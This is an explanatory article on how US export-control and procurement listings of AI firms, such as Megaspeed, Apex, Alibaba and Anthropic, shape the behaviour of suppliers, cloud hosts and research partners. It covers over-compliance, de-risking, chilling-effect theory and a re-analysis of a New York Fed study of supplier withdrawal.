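# How government listings of AI companies change the behaviour of their suppliers, cloud hosts and research partners

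## What does a government listing require of other companies?

A government listing formally names a company or institution and restricts dealings with it. The United States has several such lists, and since 2019 it has used them against AI developers, AI chip designers and server makers, most of them Chinese. The legal duties fall mainly on other firms. Chip sellers, cloud hosts, distributors and research partners have to work out which dealings with the listed company are still lawful, and whether those are worth keeping. The dealings that these bystander companies end do not always match the ones the law prohibits.

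Nobody may send items covered by US export rules to a company on the US Commerce Department's Entity List without a licence. In November 2026 the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over its purchases of Nvidia's AI chips, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting, or would divert, advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that any had done so. Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, reported that Alibaba called the listing erroneous and denied any diversion.

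A Singapore IT contractor might sell Apex American servers, send it American software and train its staff. The contractor now needs a US licence for the servers and most of the software, and the department will normally refuse one. The training is probably still lawful as long as the trainer shares no US technical information. The contractor can take the time, and perhaps hire a lawyer, to work out which work needs a licence, or it can drop Apex as a customer.

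### How the Entity List works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to its *Entity List* guidance. The grounds for listing are now much wider. BIS's *§ 744.11*, the regulation behind most AI listings, requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A risk can count even when the company cannot control it, for example when its home government keeps blocking American inspectors from checking where goods ended up. BIS cannot use § 744.11 to list a US person, which is why the Pentagon had to use other laws when it acted against the American AI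 developer Anthropic.

An exporter with a listed customer first has to determine whether the item it wants to send is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything located in the United States is subject to the EAR, as is every US-origin item wherever it is, so an American server resold in Dubai is still covered. Foreign-made goods are covered if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value for most destinations, including China, or more than 10 per cent for a few under the strictest embargoes. For some sensitive goods, any amount of controlled American content is enough. The seller has to calculate this share itself and keep the records.

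Under the foreign direct product rules, the EAR can also cover an item made abroad with no American parts if its maker used particular American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. BIS adds a footnote to some Entity List entries that applies a broader version of these rules to the listed party. Because chip factories around the world use American tools, the footnote can require a non-American chipmaker to seek an American licence before supplying a non-American customer.

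BIS lists sensitive goods subject to the EAR on its Commerce Control List and classifies the rest as EAR99, which sellers can ship to most buyers without a licence. The Entity List entries for Megaspeed and Apex require a licence "for all items subject to the EAR", including EAR99 items, so a supplier needs a licence to sell either company a keyboard as well as an AI chip. The requirement applies whenever the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee or the end user, so a supplier cannot avoid it by selling through a middleman. In nearly all cases, BIS also withholds from listed parties the licence exceptions that let many exports go ahead without a licence.

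BIS has pointed out that "exporters can always apply for a license," but each entry has its own review policy. The usual one is a presumption of denial, meaning that officials will refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Some entries are less strict. For Huawei and the other companies with the same footnote, officials review foreign-made items case by case if the items serve only telecoms equipment below the 5G level. A supplier therefore has to read the entry for the particular company.

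An End-User Review Committee decides which companies are listed. Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a name by majority vote but removes or modifies one only by unanimous vote. One department can therefore hold up a removal, although the others can take the dispute to two higher committees and finally to the President. BIS does not have to give notice or invite comment before it adds a name. A listed company can write to ask for removal, but the reply is final and Commerce's ordinary appeals procedure does not apply. Suppliers may therefore get no warning of a listing, which is likely to last.

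BIS can also require a licence without using the list. Under § 744.11, it may write to a single exporter to say that sales to a particular customer now need one. The exporter's competitors may know nothing about this requirement.

### What a listing leaves lawful

An Entity List entry controls the movement of items to the listed party, and the regulations leave several large areas of activity outside that control. Treasury blocking sanctions go further and require US persons to stop nearly all dealings with the company, including payments.

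Published software and technology are not subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), with narrow exceptions that include some encryption software. Material counts as published if it has been made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for instance on an open website, and a listed company may download it like anybody else. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that an author sends to co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing it. Results of fundamental research are excluded too, if the scientists intend to publish them and have accepted no secrecy. However, the exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a university gives a listed partner in order to do the research, and results lose their protection once a company decides to keep them proprietary.

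Companies can also sell a listed company goods that fall outside US jurisdiction. For example, a Malaysian firm can sell it a rack built in Malaysia with little or no American content and made without relevant American technology. Buying from a listed company is generally lawful too, because the licence requirement applies to what goes to that company. The buyer has to be careful only about what it sends back, such as technical specifications or a faulty American part.

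Most ordinary services also fall outside the listing's restrictions. BIS regulates activities, rather than items, in only a few cases: US persons' work connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles and certain military-intelligence users, and conduct that a specific order prohibits. An accountant, a recruiter or an advertising agency can therefore work for a listed AI company. The main risk for service providers is that nobody may finance, store, transport or service an item that they know was exported illegally, so a repair firm or a bank that learns a server was smuggled can no longer treat its work as an ordinary service.

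BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule applies according to where the customer or its ultimate parent is based, whether or not the customer is on the Entity List, so a host can now need permission to serve a Chinese customer that no agency has listed, while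 a small account for a listed one may be lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) adds that BIS made "contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of data-centre arrangements that predate it, which is a concern for cloud providers that relied on the older advice.

### Lists that bind the Pentagon and its contractors

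The Section 1260H list works differently. In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress told the Pentagon to publish an annual list, until the end of 2030, of "Chinese military companies" operating directly or indirectly in the United States. The June 2026 additions included Alibaba, the search and AI company Baidu, and the carmaker BYD. The grounds for listing can be weaker than the term "Chinese military company" implies. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) bases Alibaba's listing on an indirect affiliation with the Chinese agency that oversees state-owned companies and an affiliation with the industry ministry.

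The listing imposes duties on the Pentagon. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with the listed companies or with firms they control, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties, with an exception for components. It also may not sign contracts with firms that share a lobbyist with a listed company. An American retailer or hospital that sells nothing to the Pentagon has no new duty.

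Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list, and its subsidiary Apex is on the Commerce Department's. An American software company with no defence business can keep selling to Alibaba, within the ordinary controls on China, but needs a licence to sell the same product to Apex. Apex's listing does not extend to Alibaba. The affiliates rule would not change this, because it extends a listing only to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) puts that rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

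Two further statutes let officials treat a supplier as a supply-chain risk, and both can apply to American companies. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the Secretary of Defense and the heads of the military departments may exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or command. The statute defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert the system. Under 41 U.S.C. 4713, the head of any executive agency may exclude a supplier from that agency's information technology purchases more broadly, and its definition covers sabotage or subversion by "any person". Both statutes require a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The second also gives the supplier notice and thirty days to respond, unless the agency head finds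 the matter too urgent.

Under these two statutes, a listing binds the agency's own buyers and, through them, its contractors. An agency may refuse to let a contractor use the listed firm as a subcontractor, or direct the contractor to exclude it. Neither statute gives the agency power over the contractor's other business. A company that builds a Pentagon system may have to remove a designated AI model from that work but could still use the model in its payroll department or sell it to a bank. The Pentagon invoked both laws against Anthropic in March 2026, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

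### The main AI listings

| Date | Company or institution | Measure | Official ground, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | SenseTime and Megvii (facial recognition) | Entity List | Part in the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang |
| March 2023 | Inspur (servers) | Entity List | Acquiring US items for China's military modernisation |
| January 2025 | Zhipu (language models) and Sophgo (chips) | Entity List | Zhipu: AI research that aids military modernisation. Sophgo: work for China's domestic advanced-chip production |
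| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Inspur subsidiaries | Entity List | AI models, chips and supercomputers for military use |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Supply-chain-risk designation | Risk to Pentagon systems, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models |
| June 2026 | Alibaba and Baidu | Section 1260H list | Affiliation with Chinese state bodies |
| November 2026 | Megaspeed and Apex | Entity List | Risk of diverting advanced chips |

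The grounds for listing have shifted over these seven years, from human rights to military research to the resale of chips, but the licence requirement on suppliers has stayed much the same across the Entity List rows. Other companies therefore learn little about their own duties from the reason for a listing, though it may well affect how they view the listed company.

### Complying, and going further

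Intended compliance means doing what the listing requires and no more. The Singapore contractor complies in this sense if it cancels the server order for Apex and continues the lawful training. It still complies if it never applies for a licence, because the law leaves that choice to the seller.

Over-compliance means refusing dealings that the law still permits. The contractor would be over-complying if it dropped the training too, as would a software site that blocked Apex staff from downloading a program available to everyone else. De-risking means dropping a whole class of customers instead of judging each one's risk. A cloud reseller would be de-risking if, after reading about Apex, it closed the accounts of every Singapore company with a Chinese parent.

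A chilling effect occurs when people or firms give up lawful conduct for fear of penalty or disfavour. For example, a professor might abandon a paper with a colleague at the Beijing Academy because she worries about her next federal grant, even though both meant to publish everything. Over-compliance means doing more than the law demands, whatever the motive, so one act can be both. But a host might over-comply for reasons that have little to do with fear, such as dropping a listed customer because the account was small and the checks cost more than it earned.

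It is hard to call a refusal to sell excessive without knowing what was allowed. A seller who cannot tell whether a foreign-made server crosses the 25 per cent threshold may be right to be cautious. Officials may also welcome more caution than they can require. Congress told the Pentagon to publish the names of Chinese military companies, so investors and customers who are not bound by the procurement rules can see them too.

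Some firms cut ties before a listing because they expect one, which makes it even harder to tell what the listing itself changed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, Bot Mutiny reported, citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. That was a month after investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records and seventeen months before the listing. Nvidia may have expected a listing, or it may have doubted where the chips were going.

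## Why do companies withdraw further than the law requires?

Serving a listed customer can cost a company more than it earns, even when the sales are lawful. Somebody has to check each order against the rules, and the check may still go wrong. A distributor or a cloud reseller could set out the decision as a sum:

*Value of the account = profit − cost of checking − (chance of a violation × cost of a violation)*

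If the value is below zero, the company does better to close the account. The figures in this table are invented.

| Account | Profit | Checking | Expected loss from a violation | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unclear rules | $200,000 | $50,000 | 1% of $20 million = $200,000 | −$50,000 | Drop |
| Small, clear rules | $200,000 | $50,000 | 0.1% of $20 million = $20,000 | $130,000 | Keep |
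| Large, unclear rules | $5 million | $50,000 | 1% of $20 million = $200,000 | $4.75 million | Keep |

When the rules are unclear, the company drops the small account, even though there is a 99 per cent chance that serving it would break no rule. With a 1 per cent risk of a violation, an account has to earn more than $250,000 to be worth keeping. Small accounts go first because the cost of checking and the possible fine are the same for customers of any size. If officials make the rules clear enough to cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, the threshold falls to $70,000, and accounts that earn between $70,000 and $250,000 should come back.

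The company keeps the large account, but this assumes that both accounts have the same chance of a violation. If the large account, which earns 25 times as much as the small one, also brought 25 times the risk, the expected loss would be $5 million and the company would drop it too. Real accounts probably fall between these two cases, since one good check on a customer covers many orders.

A company that cannot afford to examine each customer has to judge them all by the group's average risk, which leads to de-risking, the practice of dropping whole groups of customers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have found that American suppliers ended relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, which fits this pattern.

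### What a mistake can cost

A seller can break US export rules by accident and still owe a civil penalty. Careful checking may persuade officials to reduce the penalty, but it is not a defence. The maximum in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, is $374,474 per violation, and the statute allows twice the value of the transaction if that is more. The dollar figure did not rise with inflation in 2026 (White House budget office, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). Officials can treat each shipment as a separate violation, so fifty small parcels could in theory cost a seller $18.7 million.

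Actual settlements vary widely. The German technology company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million over exports to Huawei, and Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reported that its cooperation spared it criminal prosecution. Extreme Networks, an American networking firm, agreed in October 2026 to pay about $1.5 million for nine apparent violations, or roughly $170,000 each. Its case fell under Treasury sanctions, not the Entity List, but it shows that a seller can be penalised because of who owns its customer. Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685* (2026) explains that the buyer's majority owner was a sanctioned Russian state company.

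Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) gives the maximum as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, which can apply to companies that make their goods outside the United States. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which could cost a firm that resells American servers far more than any fine.

Two analyses from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggest that export control violations are becoming more costly and more likely. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* describes rising penalties, pending bills that could raise fines further, and a slowdown in government training for exporters. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) adds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry while focusing on enforcement. A seller with nobody to ask is more likely to misjudge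 a borderline sale or refuse it.

### Liability for other people's exports

A company can also break the rules with an item that another party exported. General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, forbids anyone to sell, finance, buy, store, use, transport "or otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. No licence exception applies. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, a provision about goods sent to Libya, states explicitly that non-American third parties are covered.

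If smugglers bring American AI servers into a data centre in Malaysia, the prohibition could apply to the landlord who stores them, the start-up that rents time on them, a bank or a repair firm once they know about the smuggling, even though none of them exported anything. Selling the servers to an innocent buyer does not remove the risk for people who know they were smuggled.

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of aircraft that it believed had flown to Russia or Belarus in breach of the rules, to warn people that refuelling or repairing them could violate the prohibition. International Trade Insights' *BIS Signals Aggressive Enforcement Approach to Russia Related EAR Violations* (2022) called the prohibition little understood but powerful, and noted that the list was not exhaustive. A mechanic therefore could not assume that it was legal to work on an unlisted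 aircraft.

Under these rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when somebody deliberately avoids the facts. BIS also publishes "red flags", such as a buyer who will not say what a product is for, an order that does not suit the buyer's business, or a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. In 2025 it issued similar warnings for cloud hosts whose customers train AI models. A seller that notices a red flag must resolve it before going ahead.

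Checking a customer therefore carries a risk. A bank that asks where a borrower's servers came from and gets an unconvincing answer now has a suspicion on file that it cannot resolve. If it lends anyway, investigators can point to the file. If it lends without asking, they can accuse it of avoiding the facts. Turning the borrower away at the start is often the safest option, even if the servers are perfectly legal.

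A bystander may also fear being put on the Entity List, since BIS can list a company without showing that it broke any rule. In October 2025 BIS listed Chinese units of Arrow Electronics, one of the largest American distributors of electronic components. BIS soon allowed Arrow to resume normal business, the Chinese business outlet Caixin (2025) reported, but a smaller distributor might not have survived the interruption. Careful record-keeping protects a company less against being listed than against a fine, because a listing depends on what BIS thinks the company might do next.

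### The affiliates rule

Until September 2025, a seller could screen most customers by checking their names and addresses against the Entity List. BIS treated an unlisted subsidiary as a separate company, even if a listed parent owned all of it, so listed companies could easily get round the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary.

The affiliates rule closed that gap by extending the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List or on BIS's separate list of military end users. BIS modelled it on the Treasury's 50 per cent rule for sanctions, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The rule adds stakes together, so if one listed company holds 30 per cent of a firm and another holds 20 per cent, the restrictions apply to the firm.

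To comply, a seller has to know who owns its customers, including the many that turn out to have no listed owner. If it knows that a customer has a listed shareholder but not how large the stake is, it has to find out or get a licence. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that this was difficult for businesses without ready access to ownership data, and that the rule took effect immediately with only a narrow temporary licence as relief. In the invented example, the small account with a 0.1 per cent risk was worth $130,000 to the seller after $50,000 of checks. If tracing its owners raised the cost of checks to $180,000, the account would be worth nothing.

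BIS suspended the rule for every country on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. It estimated that the suspension would mean about 245 fewer licence applications over the year, according to Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50% affiliate ownership rule*. BIS estimates that each application takes 29.7 minutes to submit, so the total time saved would be about 121 hours. That figure leaves out the time sellers spend finding out who owns their customers, and the sales they give up instead of applying.

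Companies still needed to prepare during the suspension. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, warned that the rule would return automatically in November 2026 unless BIS acted, and advised companies to use the year to fill gaps in what they knew about ownership. A BIS notice that took effect on 9 November 2026 extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. BIS has not yet considered the public comments it received on the rule.

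In early December 2026, the restrictions still apply only to the companies and addresses that BIS has listed. But a distributor considering a one-year supply contract with a listed company's subsidiary cannot know whether it will need a licence for deliveries after 10 January, and may decide not to sign because of a rule that is not in force.

### The theory of chilling effects

American lawyers have studied this kind of caution mainly in relation to free speech. The Supreme Court began to use the idea of a chilling effect in the 1950s, in cases about loyalty oaths and anti-communist laws. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) gave the first comprehensive account of it. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) sets out the reasoning. Courts make mistakes and defending a case is expensive, so a rational person who is sure that an act is lawful should still allow for the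 chance that a court will decide otherwise. Lawful acts close to the legal line therefore carry a risk of punishment, and some people will give them up.

Schauer called the analysis of chilling effects a branch of decision theory, and a bystander company makes the same kind of calculation when it weighs whether to withdraw. He also distinguished "benign" deterrence, in which people refrain from what the law properly forbids, from the "invidious" chilling of activity that the Constitution protects. The distinction is useful for listings too. A distributor that refuses to ship AI chips to a smuggler has been deterred in the benign sense, even if it acted out of fear.

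Chilling effect theory is harder to apply to trade than to speech because it depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse. Youn (2013), in *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action*, explains that courts assume protecting too much speech generally does less harm than protecting too little. Nobody can assume the same about shipping too many servers rather than too few. Outside speech cases, Youn adds, courts normally accept some excess deterrence as an inevitable result of making laws. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026), in *Chill*, call the doctrine unique to the First Amendment and find the Supreme Court inconsistent about it. In 1972, for example, the Court dismissed a complaint that Army surveillance was chilling political activity, because the plaintiffs had shown only a "subjective" chill.

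A distributor that drops a lawful sale out of caution would therefore be unlikely to win a challenge to the listing on this ground. A professor who drops a joint paper has a better argument because publishing is speech, but she would probably have to show more than her own unease.

Youn also separates chill caused by an unconstitutional government act from chill caused by private reactions to a valid one. Her main example is a Washington state law that made public the names of people who signed ballot petitions. The signatories feared activists who planned to post the names online. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies can have a similar effect if a retailer with no duties under it drops Alibaba to satisfy investors or customers who have read it. Youn thinks courts have less reason to intervene in such cases, because protecting one party may mean restricting what others can lawfully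 do or say.

Penney doubts that fear of punishment explains much of this behaviour. He cites a large body of research in which people do not weigh costs and benefits in the way the theory requires and often do not know the law. He also studied views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. Views of 47 such articles fell by about 25 per cent that month. Before June they had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and afterwards they fell by about 68,000 a month. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar change. Reading Wikipedia was legal and there were no reports of arrests for it, so Penney concluded that fear of prosecution could not be the cause. He argues that when people are uncertain, they tend to do what they believe others expect of them.

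His evidence is about individuals. A company with a legal department is more likely to know the rules and calculate the risks, so the deterrence theory may well fit exporters better than it fits Wikipedia readers. Still, compliance officers look at what their competitors are doing, and nobody wants to explain to a regulator why their firm was the last one still serving a listed customer. Conformity could then keep a customer shut out even after the rules became clearer.

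### Over-reaction or sensible prevention?

Export officials could object that they want much of this caution. A seller rarely knows which orders will end in diversion, and an order can be lawful given everything the seller knows but still too risky to accept. If sellers refused only provably illegal sales, many chips would still be diverted.

Suppose that each of 100 small accounts in the invented example has a 1 per cent chance of diverting goods to a military user. Refusing them all costs the seller $15 million in profit, after checking costs, and prevents one diversion on average. The refusals may be worthwhile for the public if that diversion would have done $100 million of harm, even though 99 of the customers had done nothing wrong, but they are a waste if it would have done only $1 million. The seller counts the fine but not the harm or the refused customers' losses, so it could refuse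 too many customers or too few.

Officials sometimes later require the caution that companies have already shown. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced computing items going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have American headquarters. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS cited the risk of diversion. In October, a seller that refused to send AI chips to an unfamiliar Singapore reseller was probably going further than the law required. By December, it needed a licence for the same sale. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed long before the listing may also have been prudent. Although BIS now also judges by country, that does not prove country is an accurate guide to risk.

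The most useful evidence of a company's motive is what it refuses to do. Withholding servers from a buyer who will not name the end user may prevent a diversion. Blocking the same buyer from a public download, or refusing to do its accounts, is unlikely to prevent one, because no controlled item changes hands. A company is probably protecting its profits if its refusals follow the size of the account rather than the sensitivity of the goods, for example if it stops selling keyboards to small customers but keeps selling AI chips to a large one. A company that wants to prevent diversion would also let customers clear themselves by answering questions, whereas one that is de-risking would have no reason to ask.

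The suspension of the affiliates rule offers another way to test why sellers withdrew. It removed the legal risk of selling to unnamed subsidiaries overnight, but a listed parent could still get goods through them as easily as before. Sellers who had withdrawn only because of the penalty should have returned after November 2025, while those worried about diversion should have stayed away. However, some sellers who feared only the penalty might also have stayed away, because they might not bother to reopen an account for a suspension that could end within a year. Companies that had withdrawn to conform would return only once their competitors had. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need sellers' records of the orders they turned down and the reasons they gave at the time, which companies have little incentive to publish.

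## What did suppliers and banks do after past listings?

Companies seldom publish the orders they refuse, so economists have looked for signs of withdrawal in records of supply relationships, share prices, company accounts and bank loans. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, April 2024, revised February 2025), Crosignani, Han and colleagues tracked American suppliers before and after the US government listed one of their Chinese customers. After a listing, suppliers ended more relationships with Chinese customers, including unlisted customers, and began fewer new ones.

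This is good evidence that suppliers pull back from more customers than the government lists. But the fall in new relationships is smaller than reported in the paper's summary, and the records do not show who ended a relationship or why.

### How the New York Fed study worked

The study used the Chinese names on three BIS lists: the Entity List, a list of military end users, and the Unverified List, which names parties that BIS has been unable to check. With aliases removed, the lists contained 732 organisations, made up of 497 companies and 235 universities and other institutions.

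They then looked for these names in FactSet Revere, a commercial database of supplier and customer relationships gathered from company filings, websites, press releases and news reports. Only 92 of the 732 appeared as customers, with a total of 358 suppliers. Of those suppliers, 176 were still supplying the customer when BIS listed it, or had stopped no more than about a year earlier. The study therefore misses suppliers that left well in advance because they expected a listing. A seller like Nvidia, which dropped Megaspeed long before the listing, would probably not have counted as an affected supplier.

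The study compared each affected supplier with firms in the same broad industry and size group that also exported to China, but whose customers BIS had not listed, or had not yet listed. It measured how both groups changed from three years before a listing to three years after. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the listing, assuming the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. In the years before the listing, affected suppliers were not already ending more Chinese relationships than the comparison firms, which supports that assumption.

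This table converts the study's regression estimates into percentages. The ranges come from versions of the model with different controls.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change relative to similar firms | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships ended with all Chinese customers | 77 to 101% more | Yes |
| Relationships ended with unlisted Chinese customers | 45 to 75% more | Only weakly in two of three versions |
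| New Chinese customers | 38 to 41% fewer | Yes |
| Customers in all countries | 13% fewer | Yes |
| American customers | 9 to 11% fewer | No |
| Revenue | 8% lower | Yes |
| Employees | 7% lower | Yes |

The percentages for customers look large partly because the starting numbers are small. On average, an affected supplier dropped about one unlisted Chinese customer every two years, so the increase amounts to roughly one more lost customer every three or four years. It gained about 1.2 new Chinese customers a year, so a fall of 40 per cent means one fewer every two years. Suppliers therefore cut back more by taking on fewer new customers than by dropping unlisted ones. That makes sense, since a supplier loses no existing revenue by turning away a new customer.

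Most Chinese customers stayed with the affected suppliers, although their share of those suppliers' customers fell by 28 to 33 per cent relative to similar firms. The typical supplier became more selective but did not drop Chinese companies as a class.

### Checking the headline figures

The authors' summary puts the fall in new Chinese customers at 60 to 68 per cent. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a post that the same authors wrote for the New York Fed's blog, repeats the range and calls it "staggering". But the estimates in the study's own regression table are −0.523 and −0.472 on a logarithmic scale. The authors explain that they convert such estimates by taking the exponential and subtracting one:

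*e^(−0.523) − 1 = −0.41, and e^(−0.472) − 1 = −0.38*

That gives falls of 41 and 38 per cent. Without the minus signs, the same formula gives 69 and 60 per cent, so the published range looks like a mistake.

The 50 to 75 per cent rise in ended relationships matches the table and covers only customers that BIS had not listed. Based on the study's standard errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 75 per cent figure is about 3 to 195 per cent. Affected suppliers very likely ended more of these relationships than similar firms did, but the exact number is too uncertain to base a policy on.

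The fall in total customers is harder to explain. Chinese firms made up 9.4 per cent of the average affected supplier's customers, so even losing all of them would not produce a 13 per cent fall. The confidence interval for the fall runs from almost nothing to 24 per cent, and the largest suppliers, which count for more in the estimate, may have had more Chinese customers than average. Affected suppliers may also have been losing customers elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the listing.

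The study's best-known figure is a $130 billion loss in stock market value. In the 20 days after a listing, affected suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 per cent more than a model of normal returns predicted. The $130 billion is the estimated average loss of $857 million per supplier multiplied by 156 suppliers. An $857 million loss from a 2.5 per cent fall implies an average market value of about $34 billion, but most of these companies are far smaller. The median affected supplier has assets of $1.9 billion, against a mean of $15 billion, so a few very large companies probably account for most of the total loss. After a quarter of the 250 listing events, the supplier's shares beat the model's prediction by 2.4 per cent or more.

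### Did the share prices recover?

Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli (2025), in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, tracked the shares of 125 of these suppliers in the portfolios of American mutual funds and found an initial fall of 3.6 per cent. Actively managed funds sold some of their shares in affected suppliers within the month, but rarely the whole holding. Index funds did not trade on the news.

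The September 2026 revision of *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* adds that the suppliers' share prices later recovered. Crosignani and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The funds' selling may have pushed prices down only temporarily. Or investors may have come to see the shares as riskier and demanded a higher return for holding them, which would lower prices at first and raise returns afterwards.

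If selling pressure explains the recovery, the $130 billion overstates what listings cost suppliers. If investors demanded higher returns, suppliers bore a cost because raising money from shareholders became more expensive. Either way, the figure measures investors' first reaction and is a poor guide to permanent losses. The falls in revenue and employment are better evidence of lasting damage because they come from three years of company accounts.

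### Why did suppliers lose customers that nobody had listed?

The study offers two explanations. A supplier may fear that an unlisted Chinese customer will pass its goods to the listed one, for which the supplier could be liable. Or the listing may act as a "wake-up call" that makes the supplier think about political risk and expect more listings. The introduction to an earlier version, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), mentioned only the first explanation. The data do not yet show which is right.

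Which customers suppliers drop should depend on their motive. Suppliers worried about re-export should drop customers that trade with the listed company, especially buyers of sensitive goods. Suppliers worried about politics might drop Chinese customers of any kind. Suppliers concerned mainly about the cost of checking customers should drop the smallest accounts first. The study counts ended relationships without sorting them by product, account size or closeness to the listed company, so it cannot distinguish between these motives.

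Mutual funds' trading provides some indirect evidence. Funds that held an affected supplier also sold shares in other American companies that export to China, even when those companies had no listed customers. The selling took place within three months, though not in the first month. The funds don't export anything, so they had no re-export liability of their own. The fund study attributes the selling to worry about future rounds of controls. Suppliers' managers may have had the same worry, or may have heard about it from their shareholders, but the evidence is only about investors.

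Some unlisted customers may also have ended the relationships themselves. A Chinese manufacturer that sees a competitor lose its American parts has good reason to look for another supplier before the same thing happens to it. In an early draft of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) found that unlisted Chinese companies importing the same restricted products from the United States spent more on research and filed more patents. If these companies were developing substitutes, some of them probably then dropped their American suppliers. FactSet records the end of a relationship the same way whichever side ended it.

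A relationship can also disappear from FactSet while the sales continue, because the database depends on what companies and journalists make public. A supplier might take a Chinese customer's name off its website after a listing to avoid attention.

Other American rules may have required some of the withdrawal. Most affected suppliers make electronics or industrial machinery, and the study's industry groups are broad enough to put a chip designer with a maker of household appliances. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to all of China, and the supply data run to September 2023. The study argues that tariffs and subsidies in the same period applied too widely to explain its results. The chip rules are a more serious problem because they affected chip sellers much more than other companies in the same industry group. A chip supplier that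 dropped an unlisted Chinese customer in 2023 may just have been obeying those rules.

Over-compliance therefore probably explains only part of the increase. Researchers could measure over-compliance better with shipping records. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, uses export records that include the product classifications on which controls depend. It found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, and that the 2014 restrictions on Russia made American firms less likely to export the targeted goods there. Those restrictions covered a country, but researchers could use similar records after a listing to see whether suppliers also stopped sending unlisted customers goods that needed no licence.

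### The suppliers that stayed with Huawei

The New York Fed study reports averages, which can hide companies that did the opposite. *Navigating Targeted Sanctions* (Bai and Li, 2026) traced American suppliers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that BIS listed in May 2019. Of the 40 companies that supplied Huawei before 2018, 21 stopped after the restrictions took full effect in 2020, and 19 continued through 2023. Another 12 American companies first supplied Huawei in 2020 or later.

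Suppliers could sometimes keep selling to Huawei lawfully. BIS repeatedly issued temporary licences that allowed broad classes of sales, and it tightened the rules only in the second half of 2020. Some goods also fell outside the rules or could qualify for a licence. Bai and Li could not see individual companies' licence applications, so they do not know how many of the 21 left because BIS had refused them a licence.

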